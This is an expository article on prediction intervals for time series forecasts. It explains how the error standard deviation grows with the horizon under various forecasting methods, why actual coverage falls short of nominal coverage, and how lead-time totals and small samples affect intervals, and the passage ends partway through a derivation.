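# Normal-error prediction intervals for multi-step forecasts and their actual coverage

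## Forecast errors, prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Forecasters add one to a point forecast (a single-number prediction) to show how far off the forecast may be. The most common kind extends 1.96 standard deviations above and below the forecast, using the standard deviation of the forecast's errors, which has to be estimated from past data. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

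Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, illustrates the practical value of intervals with a sales manager who wants one target figure. Whatever the figure, the manager risks either losing money on unsold stock or losing sales because there is too little stock. An interval shows the size of both risks if its width is right. In the survey, Chatfield also concludes that intervals are too narrow on average, so more than 5 percent of outcomes fall outside 95 percent intervals.

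### A forecast and its error

Take a made-up shop with nine months of sales for one product:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 106 | 101 | 108 | 110 | 102 | 105 | 102 | 104 |

The simplest forecasting rule, the naive method, repeats the latest value. September's value is 104, so at the end of September the method gives a point forecast of 104 for both October and December. September is the forecast origin, the last time point whose data the forecaster uses. The horizon, h, is the number of time steps from the origin to the time being forecast, so h is 1 for October and 3 for December.

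Suppose sales then come in at 111 in October, 113 in November and 118 in December. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so it is +7 for October and +14 for December. A forecast for December made at the end of November would have been 113, with an error of only +5. The error for December therefore depends on the forecast's origin and horizon, and Chatfield's notation for a forecast error includes both.

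A residual is the one-step error of a fitted model on the same data used to fit it. Suppose the shop refines its rule to "last month's sales plus the average monthly rise", which over these nine months is (104 − 100)/8 = 0.5 units. The rule gives 106.5 for March, when actual sales were 101, so the residual is −5.5. This is not a forecast error, because the 0.5 depends on September's sales, which the shop could not have known in February.

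This matters because forecasters have residuals available, and residuals tend to be smaller than real forecast errors. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, measures the gap for the same rule on daily values of the Dow Jones stock index. The typical residual (the square root of the mean squared residual) was 22.5 points. Re-estimating the average rise each day from earlier days only gave a typical forecast error of 22.7 points. The gap is small, as one would expect with one estimated number and nearly 300 days of data. It can be much larger for more flexible models. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a standard series of airline passenger data. Their one-step errors on held-out data (observations not used in fitting) had about twice the standard deviation of their errors on the fitting data.

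### The normal interval

Write sigma for the standard deviation of the one-step error and sigma_h for the standard deviation of the h-step error. The 95 percent normal interval is then

point forecast ± 1.96 × estimated sigma_h.

The multiplier follows from the assumption that the h-step error has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma_h. Dividing the error by sigma_h gives a standard normal variable. The probability that this variable lies between −z and z is 2Φ(z) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that it falls below z. For a 95 percent interval, setting this equal to 0.95 gives Φ(z) = 0.975 and z = 1.96, which leaves 2.5 percent in each tail. The same calculation gives 1.28 for an 80 percent interval and 1.64 for a 90 percent one. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Prediction intervals*, list others, from 0.67 for 50 percent to 2.58 for 99 percent.

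For the shop's naive method, the residuals are the monthly changes: +6, −5, +7, +2, −8, +3, −3 and +2. Their squares average 25, so the estimate of sigma is 5. October's 95 percent interval is 104 ± 9.8, or about 94 to 114, and its 80 percent interval is 104 ± 6.4, or about 98 to 110. The actual value, 111, falls inside the 95 percent interval and just outside the 80 percent interval.

The December interval uses sigma_3, which is larger than sigma because three months of shocks accumulate between September and December. For the naive method, sigma_3 is 5 × √3, or about 8.7, assuming the monthly shocks are uncorrelated. The 95 percent interval is then 87 to 121, which contains December's 118. If the shop had reused October's margin of 9.8, the interval would have missed 118.

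The formula also requires an unbiased forecast, meaning one whose errors average zero. Chatfield points this out because the interval is symmetric around the forecast and because the standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors only when the forecast is unbiased.

### What the probability refers to

A prediction interval is a range for one future observation, which is itself random, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run average of monthly sales. Many writers use "confidence interval" for both.

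As data accumulate, the confidence interval for an average narrows much more than the prediction interval for a new observation. Suppose sales vary around a constant average with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster uses the average of the past T months as the forecast. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is roughly ± 1.96 × 10/√T, which is ± 2 at 100 months and ± 0.2 at 10,000. The prediction interval for next month is ± 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/T), which is ± 19.7 at 100 months and ± 19.6 at 10,000. It barely narrows because a longer history improves the estimate of the average but doesn't reduce the random variation in next month's sales.

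A second consequence, which Wolf and Wunderli (2015) point out in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, is that no amount of past data will make a forecast error normal if the shocks are not. By the central limit theorem, averages over many observations are generally close to normal even when the observations are not, which justifies the 1.96 in most confidence intervals. A forecast error, however, depends mainly on one or a few future shocks.

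The stated probability also applies to one date at a time. If a forecaster draws twelve 95 percent intervals on a chart, one for each month of the coming year, the chance that sales stay within all of them is less than 95 percent, though it is natural to read the chart as a 95 percent band for the whole year. If hits and misses in different months were independent, the chance would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 percent. They usually aren't independent, and then we can only say in general that the chance lies somewhere between 40 and 95 percent.

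Wolf and Wunderli simulated 1,000 series of 100 observations from a model in which each value depends on the previous two plus a random shock, and continued each series 100 times. For each future step they built a separate interval with a stated probability of 90 percent, using simulation instead of the normal formula. Every interval contained the actual value in 64.2 percent of cases over 6 steps, 46.5 percent over 12 and 27.2 percent over 24. A region designed to contain the whole path did so in 89.3 percent of cases over 24 steps, but its average width was 11.4, against 6.7 for the separate intervals. Allowing up to two misses among the 24 steps reduced the average width to 9.0.

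A cruder fix is to split the 5 percent risk of a miss evenly over the dates. For twelve months, each interval then needs 99.6 percent coverage, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.87. If the individual intervals are right, this guarantees a probability of at least 95 percent that all twelve outcomes fall inside their intervals, though Wolf and Wunderli consider the intervals needlessly wide.

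### Nominal and actual coverage

The nominal coverage of a prediction interval is the probability the forecaster assigns to it, such as 95 percent. Actual coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Undercoverage means that actual coverage is below nominal coverage, a sign that the intervals are too narrow.

A single interval either contains the outcome or misses it, so actual coverage has to be measured over many intervals. Forecasters usually hold out the latest part of a series, fit the model to the rest, compute the intervals and count how many contain the outcome. They can then move the forecast origin forward one step and repeat, keeping a separate count for each horizon. Estimates from few intervals are imprecise. A method with exactly 95 percent coverage will miss three or more times out of 20 in about 8 percent of such trials, and will miss none in 36 percent.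 Average coverage can also be misleading, since intervals that are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones may still contain 95 percent of outcomes overall.

According to the Python tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, models that fit poorly give intervals that are too wide, while more complex methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow. But a poorly fitting model also makes large errors, so its wide intervals may still have about the right coverage.

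How much coverage does a wrong standard deviation cost? Let s be the value the forecaster uses and let the true sigma_h be k times s. The error is then k × s × Z, where Z is standard normal. The interval contains the outcome when the error is no larger than 1.96 × s in either direction, which happens when Z lies between −1.96/k and 1.96/k. So

actual coverage = 2Φ(1.96/k) − 1.

For other nominal levels, replace 1.96 with the matching multiplier. The table gives actual coverage in percent.

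| k (true sigma_h ÷ value used) | Nominal 80 | Nominal 90 | Nominal 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89 | 96 | 99 |
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| 1.1 | 76 | 87 | 93 |
| 1.25 | 69 | 81 | 88 |
| 1.56 | 59 | 71 | 79 |
| 2 | 48 | 59 | 67 |

If the error standard deviation is 25 percent larger than the forecaster thought, outcomes fall outside the 95 percent interval 12 percent of the time instead of 5. If the shop had used its one-month sigma for December, k would have been √3, or 1.73, and coverage would have been 74 percent. With the neural networks Chatfield describes, a forecaster who took sigma from the fitting errors would have k near 2 and, if the errors were normal, would miss about a third of the time.

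Overestimating sigma_h raises coverage less than underestimating it lowers coverage. If a forecaster's estimate is 25 percent too high half the time and 20 percent too low the other half, nominal 95 percent intervals have 98.6 percent coverage in the first case and 88.3 percent in the second, for an average of about 93 percent. Intervals can therefore fall short of 95 percent coverage even when the estimate is right on average.

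Bias also lowers coverage, but k doesn't capture it. If forecasts are too low by one sigma_h on average, a 95 percent interval of the correct width covers 83 percent of outcomes, and nearly all of the misses fall above the interval.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Why would the true sigma_h be larger than the one in the formula? Hyndman (2014), in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, lists four sources of uncertainty in a time series forecast:

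1. the random error term;
2. the parameter estimates;
3. the choice of model for the historical data;
4. whether the process that generated the historical data will continue.

For the shop, the random error is the ordinary variation in sales, which would remain even if the forecaster had the perfect model. The estimated parameter is the average monthly rise of 0.5 units, and nine months of data could easily have given 2 or −1 instead. The choice of model includes whether to include a trend and whether to treat December as a special month. The series runs only from January to September, so it cannot settle the question about December. The past pattern also might not continue, for example if a competitor opens next door in November.

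According to Hyndman, standard intervals generally count only the first source. The shop's forecaster computes the standard deviation of the residuals and proceeds as though the estimated rise were the true one and the model were correct and would stay correct. A plug-in interval is one that treats the estimated parameters as the true ones. Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni, in *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, say that its coverage may differ substantially from the nominal value for this reason.

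The second source is harder to include because exact formulas exist only for some simple cases. One is the shop's refined rule, a random walk with drift, in which each value is the previous one plus an average rise or fall (the drift) and a random shock. Hyndman simulated 50 observations of such a series and forecast 40 steps ahead with two functions from the same software package, only one of which allows for uncertainty in the estimated drift. By the textbook formula, this allowance widens the interval at step 40 by a factor of √(1 + 40/50), or about 1.34. With k = 1.34 in the coverage formula, the interval that ignores drift uncertainty covers about 86 percent instead of 95, even though the model is exactly right. At step 1 the factor is 1.01, which makes no practical difference.

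*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (Ellis, 2016) lists five sources of uncertainty instead of four, because it separates whether the type of model is right from how many terms the model should have. Ellis adds that the intervals people compute in ordinary regression usually do account for parameter uncertainty, so someone who comes to forecasting from regression may wrongly expect forecast intervals to do the same.

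Hyndman puts the actual coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weight recent observations more heavily than old ones, at between 71 and 87 percent. If a wrong standard deviation were the only fault, the standard deviation of the actual errors would be k times the one used in the intervals, with k about 1.85 at 71 percent coverage and 1.3 at 87 percent. The intervals would then account for only about 30 to 60 percent of the variance of the actual errors.

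## How the error standard deviation grows with the horizon

The shop's September forecast for December was 14 units too low. Sales rose by 7 in October, 2 in November and 5 in December, so the error is the sum of three monthly changes that the forecaster could not have known in September. Errors from most standard forecasting methods also break down into the shocks that occur between the forecast origin and the target date. The methods differ in how much of each shock remains at the target date.

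### From shocks to sigma_h

A shock is the part of a value that nobody could have predicted from earlier data. Suppose that the shocks average zero, are uncorrelated and all have standard deviation sigma. Let w_j, the weight of a shock after j steps, be the number of units by which a one-unit shock moves the value j steps later, so w_0 = 1.

Write T for the forecast origin. The value at T + h is then a fixed part (such as a long-run average) plus

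shock(T+h) + w_1 × shock(T+h−1) + … + w_(h−1) × shock(T+1) + w_h × shock(T) + w_(h+1) × shock(T−1) + …

The terms from shock(T) onwards have already happened. A forecaster who knows the model can recover them from the data, because each one is the gap between an observed value and its one-step forecast. The other h shocks lie in the future, and the best guess for each is its average, zero. So the point forecast consists of the fixed part plus the known shocks, and subtracting it from the actual value leaves

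error = shock(T+h) + w_1 × shock(T+h−1) + … + w_(h−1) × shock(T+1).

Multiplying a shock by w_j multiplies its variance by w_j squared, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add up. Therefore

sigma_h² = sigma² × (1 + w_1² + w_2² + … + w_(h−1)²).

For the shop's naive method every weight is 1, so sigma_3² is 25 × 3 = 75 and sigma_3 is 8.7, as before.

Each extra step adds a squared number to the variance, so under these assumptions sigma_h never falls as the horizon grows. The formula also contains no data values. For exponential smoothing models of this type, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) note in *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* that, apart from sigma, the variance depends only on the horizon and the smoothing parameters. An interval computed in a turbulent month is therefore as wide as one computed in a calm month, unless the forecaster re-estimates sigma.

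If the shocks are correlated, the variance has extra terms. For a two-step forecast from the naive method, a correlation of 0.3 between successive changes raises the variance from 2 × sigma² to 2.6 × sigma², which makes the true sigma_2 14 percent larger than the formula gives. This is one reason forecasters check the residuals for correlation.

### Random walks and seasonal repeats

Each value of a random walk is the previous value plus a new shock, so shocks never fade. The weights on the shocks are therefore all 1, and sigma_h = sigma × √h. An interval four steps ahead is twice as wide as an interval one step ahead. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply this formula to the Dow Jones index, with a last value of 3830 and a residual standard deviation of 22. Their 95 percent interval runs from 3787 to 3873 for the next day and from 3694 to 3966 for the tenth day. Estimating a drift term widens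 the interval further.

The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so the forecast for next December is last December's sales. Behind it lies a model in which each value equals the value one season-cycle before plus a shock. With m periods in the cycle, a shock has weight 1 after m, 2m, 3m steps and so on, and weight 0 in between. Counting the weights up to h − 1 gives

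sigma_h = sigma × √(⌊(h − 1)/m⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. For monthly data with sigma = 10, sigma_h is 10 for all of the first twelve months, 14.1 for the next twelve and 17.3 for the twelve after that. The sigma here is the standard deviation of year-on-year changes, which may differ a good deal from that of month-to-month changes.

The flat stretches occur because, under the model, January's shock does not affect February. The forecasts for next January and next February therefore each differ from the actual value by exactly one shock.

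### Series that return to an average

In a first-order autoregression, a fixed fraction φ of this period's deviation from the long-run average carries over to the next period, and a new shock is added. Two steps ahead, the deviation is

φ² × (deviation at T) + φ × shock(T+1) + shock(T+2).

A shock therefore has weight φ after one step, φ² after two and φ^j after j. With φ between −1 and 1 the squared weights shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite:

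sigma_h² = sigma² × (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²).

As h grows, φ^(2h) goes to zero and sigma_h levels off at sigma/√(1 − φ²), the standard deviation of the series. Far enough ahead, the latest observation no longer helps the forecast, and the interval is the range in which the series normally moves.

With φ = 0.8 and sigma = 10, the ceiling on sigma_h is 16.7. Sigma_h is 12.8 at two steps, 16.1 at six and 16.6 at twelve, so nearly all the widening happens in the first six months of a monthly forecast. With φ = 0.99 the ceiling is 70.9. Sigma_12 is then 32.8, close to the 34.6 of a random walk, so the two models give similar intervals at twelve steps. At a hundred steps, sigma_h is 66 for the φ = 0.99 model and 100 for the random walk, so at long horizons it matters a lot whether the model assumes that the series returns to its average.

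Models with more past values behave similarly but can take longer to settle. In *STAT 520*, a university course on time series, Hitchcock fits an autoregression on three past values to the square roots of hare counts. The forecasts still show a cycle 25 years ahead, and the 95 percent limits approach their final values slowly.

The autoregression and the random walk are both ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past shocks, often after differencing (taking the changes between successive values). Every ARIMA model has a list of shock weights, which can exceed 1. If half of each month's change carries over into the next month's change, a one-unit shock leaves the series 1 unit higher at first, 1.5 units higher a month later, 1.75 after two months, and eventually 2. With sigma = 10, sigma_12 is 64, almost twice the value for a random walk.

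### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and uses it as the forecast for every horizon. After each new observation, the method moves the level by a fraction α of the latest one-step error:

new level = old level + α × error.

A shock thus shifts the level by α times its size, and the shift stays. All the weights from w_1 onwards equal α, and

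sigma_h² = sigma² × (1 + (h − 1) × α²).

At α = 1 the level is always the latest value, and the formula reduces to the random walk's. At α = 0 the level never moves and sigma_h stays at sigma. Between these values, the interval can widen very slowly. With α = 0.3 it takes about 34 steps to double in width, compared with four for a random walk.

*Forecasting Process Details*, part of the manual for the SAS statistical software, derives the same variance from the ARIMA model that matches simple smoothing. But many people use smoothing without asking which model it matches, and then it isn't obvious that the formula is justified. Chatfield considers it reasonable to use the formula as long as the one-step errors show no obvious correlation and the data have no trend or other feature that the method leaves out.

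The formula can overstate sigma_h when that condition fails. Suppose a series varies independently around a constant average and a forecaster smooths it with α = 0.3. The smoothed level misses the true average by the same amount at every horizon, so the true sigma_h does not change with the horizon. The formula nonetheless gives a sigma_12 that is 41 percent larger than sigma. Successive one-step errors would have a correlation of −0.15, but a forecaster would need about 170 observations to distinguish a correlation of that size from chance variation.

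### Holt's trend method

Holt's method adds a slope to the level. Each one-step error moves the level by α times the error and the slope by β times the error, and the forecast h steps ahead is the level plus h times the slope. A shock changes where the forecast line starts and also how steeply it climbs, so after j steps its weight is α + βj. The weights now keep growing. Adding up their squares gives

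sigma_h² = sigma² × [1 + (h − 1) × (α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6)].

When β is above zero and the horizon h is long, the error variance grows with the cube of h, so the standard deviation grows roughly as h to the power 1.5. Doubling a long horizon multiplies the interval width by about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for a random walk.

Readers who check these numbers against software need to know which definition of β is used. Holt's original method applies its second parameter to the change in the level, where the error has already been multiplied by α. The slope therefore moves by α × (second parameter) × error, and the β above is the product of α and that parameter. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, writes out the product and complains of an "appalling variety of notation" among authors. With α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and sigma = 10, sigma_12 is 70.3. If the 0.2 is instead Holt's original parameter,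 β is 0.16 and sigma_12 is 61.6.

The table compares sigma_h across the four methods, all with a one-step sigma of 10. The Holt row uses β as the product.

| Method | Weight after j steps | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 | h = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 34.6 | 49.0 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.8 | 0.8^j | 14.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| Simple smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
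| Holt, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.2j | 18.5 | 33.5 | 70.3 | 166.4 |

Simple smoothing has a narrower interval than the autoregression at 12 steps and a wider one at 24, with the widths equal at about 21 steps. Each shock has a small permanent effect under simple smoothing, which eventually adds more to the forecast error variance than the large temporary effect under the autoregression.

Holt's method does not always give such wide intervals. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.02, which describe a series whose slope changes slowly, sigma_12 is only 17.3, half that of a random walk. The cubic growth in variance eventually dominates, and from about 63 steps onwards the Holt interval is wider than the random walk interval.

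Forecasters who don't expect a trend to continue forever can damp it by shrinking the slope by a constant factor at every step. A shock's weight then levels off instead of growing without limit. With α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and a damping factor of 0.9, sigma_12 falls from 70.3 to 54.8 and sigma_24 from 166 to 97.

Unlike all of these methods, a linear trend model produces intervals that hardly widen with the horizon. *Simple forecasting models*, course notes from Duke University, attributes this to the model's assumption that the data vary randomly around one unchanging line, and describes the intervals as usually too narrow because that assumption often fails. Holt's method and a fitted line can give nearly the same point forecast for next year, with one interval several times as wide as the other.

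### Seasonality and Holt-Winters

The Holt-Winters method extends Holt's method by adding a seasonal pattern, which it also updates after each error. In the additive version, the pattern consists of amounts added to or subtracted from the trend, such as 20 units added in December. Forecasters used this version for decades with poor interval formulas or none.

In *Prediction intervals for the Holt-Winters forecasting procedure*, Yar and Chatfield (1990) derived intervals without assuming a particular model for the series. They assumed that the one-step errors are uncorrelated, expressed the h-step error in terms of the one-step errors in between, and took its variance, as in the derivation above. Each one-step error has weight α + βj, as in Holt's method, plus γ whenever j is a whole number of years, where γ is the fraction of each error that goes into the seasonal pattern. For monthly data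 with α = 0.3, no trend and γ = 0.2, the seasonal term makes no difference in the first twelve months. At 24 months it raises the sigma_h multiplier from 1.75 to 1.80.

Yar and Chatfield found some large discrepancies between their intervals and those from other approaches. They rejected approaches that rest on an unsuitable fixed model of the series and those that use one general approximation for every series. In *Error Analysis for Winters' Additive Seasonal Forecasting System*, McKenzie (1984) derived the variance of the method's forecast errors under such a fixed model, with a constant level, a straight trend, an unchanging seasonal pattern and independent noise. Without a trend, the variance is the same at every horizon. With a trend but no seasonality, it grows with the square of the horizon because the error in the estimated slope accumulates. Holt's variance formula has a cubic term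 because it also allows the true slope to change.

McKenzie also found that some ordinary choices of the three smoothing constants, all between 0 and 1, give an infinite error variance. With these constants, the earliest observations keep or even gain influence on the forecast as time passes. Numerical work that McKenzie cites found no such cases for seasons of up to four periods, so the problem can affect monthly and weekly data but not quarterly data.

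In multiplicative Holt-Winters, the seasonal pattern consists of factors, such as 1.2 times the trend for December, and the rule that sigma_h never falls no longer holds. An error in the estimated level is multiplied by the seasonal factor of the target date, so it causes a larger forecast error in a busy season than in a quiet one. If the shocks are proportional to the size of the series, they are also larger in the busy season.

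Hyndman and colleagues give exact figures for a made-up quarterly series of this kind, with a level of 100, growth of 2 per quarter, seasonal factors of 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, and shocks with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the forecast. The bottom row of this table shows the standard deviation divided by the forecast.

| Quarters ahead | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
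| Forecast | 121.0 | 100.8 | 136.8 | 92.8 | 129.8 | 108.0 | 146.4 | 99.2 |
| sigma_h | 7.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| sigma_h, % of forecast | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 |

The uncertainty rises at every step in percentage terms, but in units it rises and falls with the seasons. The interval for the twelfth quarter is narrower than the one for the ninth.

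The same thing happens with real data. In *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995) fitted a model whose forecasts essentially match those of the multiplicative Holt-Winters method to quarterly retail sales in Canada, and computed 90 percent intervals for two held-out years. The half-width grew from 5 percent of the forecast in the first quarter to 15 percent in the eighth, but the full width in money fell slightly from the fourth quarter, the December peak, to the fifth, the weak March quarter. A seasonal naive forecast with proportional errors had half-widths of 16 percent throughout the first year and 22 to 23 percent in the second, an increase that matches the factor of √2 in the seasonal naive formula. Both methods' intervals contained all eight outcomes. The naive method's intervals were much wider, although its point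 forecasts were slightly better.

Models that give the same point forecasts can have prediction intervals of different widths. Koehler, Snyder and Ord, in *Forecasting Models and Prediction Intervals for the Multiplicative Holt-Winters Method*, present several models that all give the multiplicative Holt-Winters forecasts. The error variance is constant in some and varies with the trend, the season or both in others. To choose among them, a forecaster has to check whether past errors were larger in busy seasons.

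The errors of these multiplicative models are not exactly normal even when the shocks are, because the model multiplies random quantities together. This may matter little when the shocks are small. Hyndman and colleagues forecast a French company's quarterly exports, which had shocks of about 3.5 percent, and found that intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations were close to percentiles of 20,000 simulated futures over three years of forecasts.

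### The square-root shortcut

People who have only a one-step sigma often multiply it by √h to get sigma_h, whatever method made the forecast. This rule holds for a random walk but can be seriously wrong for other methods. Chatfield calls it the best-known of several "approximate" formulas and advises against using it at all. Chatfield also considers it unnecessary, because a forecaster without a proper formula can nearly always measure the spread of past h-step errors directly or simulate. Koehler (1990), in *An inappropriate prediction interval*, had already objected to the rule, describing it as a misconception in the applied forecasting literature.

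The shortcut is correct only if the squared shock weights add up to h − 1 at every horizon, so each squared weight has to be 1. Its intervals are too wide when the squared weights are below 1 and too narrow when they are above 1.

Suppose each of the four methods gives a point forecast of 500 for twelve steps ahead, with sigma = 10. The shortcut gives the same interval, 432 to 568, for all of them.

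| Method | sigma_12 | Correct 95 percent interval | Actual coverage of 432 to 568 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 34.6 | 432 to 568 | 95% |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.8 | 16.6 | 467 to 533 | over 99.9% |
| Simple smoothing, α = 0.3 | 14.1 | 472 to 528 | over 99.9% |
| Holt, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 70.3 | 362 to 638 | 67% |

For the autoregression and simple smoothing, the shortcut interval is more than twice the correct width. A shop that set its stock by the upper limit would hold 568 units when 528 would be enough. For this Holt forecast, the interval is half the correct width, and a third of outcomes fall outside it. In the slower Holt example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.02, the shortcut interval is twice the correct width at twelve steps and too narrow beyond 63.

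Assuming no growth is the opposite mistake. Ord and colleagues tested a stock-control convention that treats the prediction error as no larger at long horizons than at short ones. They generated 1,000 quarterly series from their multiplicative Holt-Winters model and counted how many outcomes fell inside nominal 90 percent intervals. With 200 observations per series, the convention's intervals covered 64 percent of outcomes one quarter ahead and 38 percent eight quarters ahead. Intervals from the model's own variance covered 90 and 86 percent. The missing growth can't explain the shortfall at one quarter, which probably came from averaging errors over the whole history even though the errors in these series grow with the level.

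### Totals over several periods

A shop that waits three months for a delivery cares more about total sales over those months than about sales in any one of them. Stock controllers call the waiting time the lead time and the total the lead-time demand. The point forecast of the total is the sum of the monthly forecasts. The prediction interval is harder to calculate because the monthly forecast errors are not independent.

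At the end of September the shop's naive forecast is 104 for each of the next three months, or 312 in total. October's shock raises sales in October, November and December, so it enters the total three times. November's enters twice and December's once:

error of total = 3 × shock(Oct) + 2 × shock(Nov) + shock(Dec).

With shocks of 7, 2 and 5, the forecast error is 3 × 7 + 2 × 2 + 5 = 30, so actual sales were 342 against a forecast of 312. The error variance is 25 × (9 + 4 + 1) = 350, which gives a standard deviation of 18.7 and a 95 percent interval of 312 ± 37, or 275 to 349.

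Adding the three monthly margins (9.8, 13.9 and 17.0) gives ± 41 instead. This is too wide because standard deviations add only when errors are perfectly correlated. Here the excess is only 11 percent, because errors in a random walk are strongly correlated from month to month. For sales that vary independently around a known average, with sigma = 10, the correct margin for a twelve-month total is ± 68, but adding the monthly margins gives ± 235.

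In general, let C_j = 1 + w_1 + … + w_j, the total effect of a shock over its own period and the next j. Then

variance of the total = sigma² × (C_0² + C_1² + … + C_(h−1)²), with C_0 = 1.

For simple exponential smoothing C_j is 1 + jα, and Hyndman and colleagues simplify the sum to

sigma² × h × [1 + α(h − 1) + α²(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6].

Stock controllers have often used only the first part, sigma² × h, and so multiplied sigma by √h. For totals, this is right when the periods are independent and the average is known, but wrong when the level drifts. Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan, in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, attribute the error to ignoring correlations between forecasts for different periods ahead. With α = 0.3, sigma = 10 and twelve months, the standard deviation of the total is 98.6, but the √h rule gives 34.6. The correct 95 percent margin is ± 193. The rule gives ± 68,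 which would cover only about half of outcomes. Adding the monthly limits gives ± 286. Even with α = 0.1, the correct standard deviation is 59 percent higher than the rule gives. Snyder, Koehler and Ord, in *Lead time demand for simple exponential smoothing*, proposed a formula to correct this underestimate.

The error standard deviation is sigma × √h both for a single value of a random walk h steps ahead and for the total of h independent values, and the two cases are easily confused. Chatfield and Koehler (1991) wrote a note, *On confusing lead time demand with h-period-ahead forecasts*, about published papers whose results were invalid because of this confusion.

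All these formulas are for a known lead time. If a delivery may take longer than planned, the number of months in the total is uncertain, and the variance gains a term that depends on the level of sales. Hyndman and colleagues give the formula for simple smoothing when the lead time follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. With an average lead time of 12 periods, sales averaging 2 per period, sigma = 1 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is 9.0, compared with 5.5 when the lead time is exactly 12 periods.

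## Estimating the standard deviation from limited data

The formulas for sigma_h treat sigma and the shock weights as known. A forecaster has to estimate both from the series, along with any average, drift or seasonal pattern in the model. With a long series, the estimation error is small and hardly matters. With 20 or 30 observations, nominal 95 percent intervals can cover 85 percent of outcomes or fewer, even if the model is exactly right and the shocks are normal.

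### Why residuals understate sigma

Fitting a model means choosing its coefficients so that the squared residuals are as small as possible. The residuals therefore come out smaller, in total, than the shocks that produced the data. The simplest case is a series that varies independently around a constant average, for which a forecaster has T observations. The squared deviations from the true average split exactly into two parts:

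sum of (value − true average)² = sum of (value − sample average)² + T × (sample average − true average)².

The left side is T × sigma² on average. The sample average has variance sigma²/T, so the last term is sigma² on average. That leaves (T − 1) × sigma² for the squared residuals, so dividing their sum by T gives a variance estimate that is too low on average. Dividing by T − 1 removes the bias. In a regression with p fitted coefficients, the right divisor is T − p, called the degrees of freedom.

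Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting time series models, estimates the error variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of residuals, unless the software applies a correction. With 20 residuals, this understates sigma by about 3 percent for a model with one coefficient, 13 percent with five, and 29 percent with ten.

The shop's naive method has no coefficients, so it was correct to divide the sum of its eight squared changes by 8, and sigma is still 5. The refined rule adds an estimated rise of 0.5 units a month, which lowers the sum of squares from 200 to 198. Dividing by 8 gives a sigma of 4.97, which makes the rule look slightly more accurate than the naive method, but dividing by 7 to account for the estimated rise gives 5.32, which makes it look slightly less accurate.

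### The t multiplier

The corrected variance estimate is right on average, but in any one series it will be too high or too low. Low estimates reduce coverage more than high ones increase it, so a multiplier of 1.96 is still too small. A normal error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its 95 percent multiplier is 2.57 with 5 degrees of freedom, 2.23 with 10, 2.09 with 20, 2.04 with 30 and 1.98 with 100.

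The shop calculated its October interval of 104 ± 9.8 using a multiplier of 1.96 and a standard deviation estimated from eight changes. The t multiplier for 8 degrees of freedom is 2.31, so the margin should have been 11.5. Intervals calculated the shop's way cover about 91 percent of outcomes.

The remaining correction is for the error in the coefficients themselves. For a regression, the exact one-step interval is

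forecast ± t × s × √(1 + d),

where s is the corrected estimate of sigma and d measures how uncertain the fitted line is at the point being forecast. For a constant average d is 1/T, as in the opening section. For p coefficients it averages p/T over the data used in the fit. Setting d to that value gives the one-step coverage, in percent, of a nominal 95 percent interval that has none of the three corrections:

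| Observations | 1 coefficient | 5 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 69.1 |
| 20 | 92.2 | 85.0 |
| 50 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| 200 | 94.7 | 94.3 |

Once the series is reasonably long for the number of coefficients, doubling its length roughly halves the shortfall in coverage. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) state in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* that, under certain regularity conditions, the coverage error of a plug-in interval is of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations. This result gives only the rate at which the error shrinks, and the size of the error at, say, 40 observations depends on the model.

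### A random walk with estimated drift

For a random walk with drift, the whole effect has a simple formula. Write c for the drift. The value h steps ahead is the latest value, plus h × c, plus the sum of h future shocks. The forecaster replaces c with the average of the T − 1 changes in the data, and that average equals c plus the average of T − 1 past shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value leaves

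error = (sum of h future shocks) − h × (average of T − 1 past shocks).

The first part has variance h × sigma². The average of past shocks has variance sigma²/(T − 1), and multiplying it by h multiplies the variance by h². Past and future shocks are uncorrelated, so the two variances add up:

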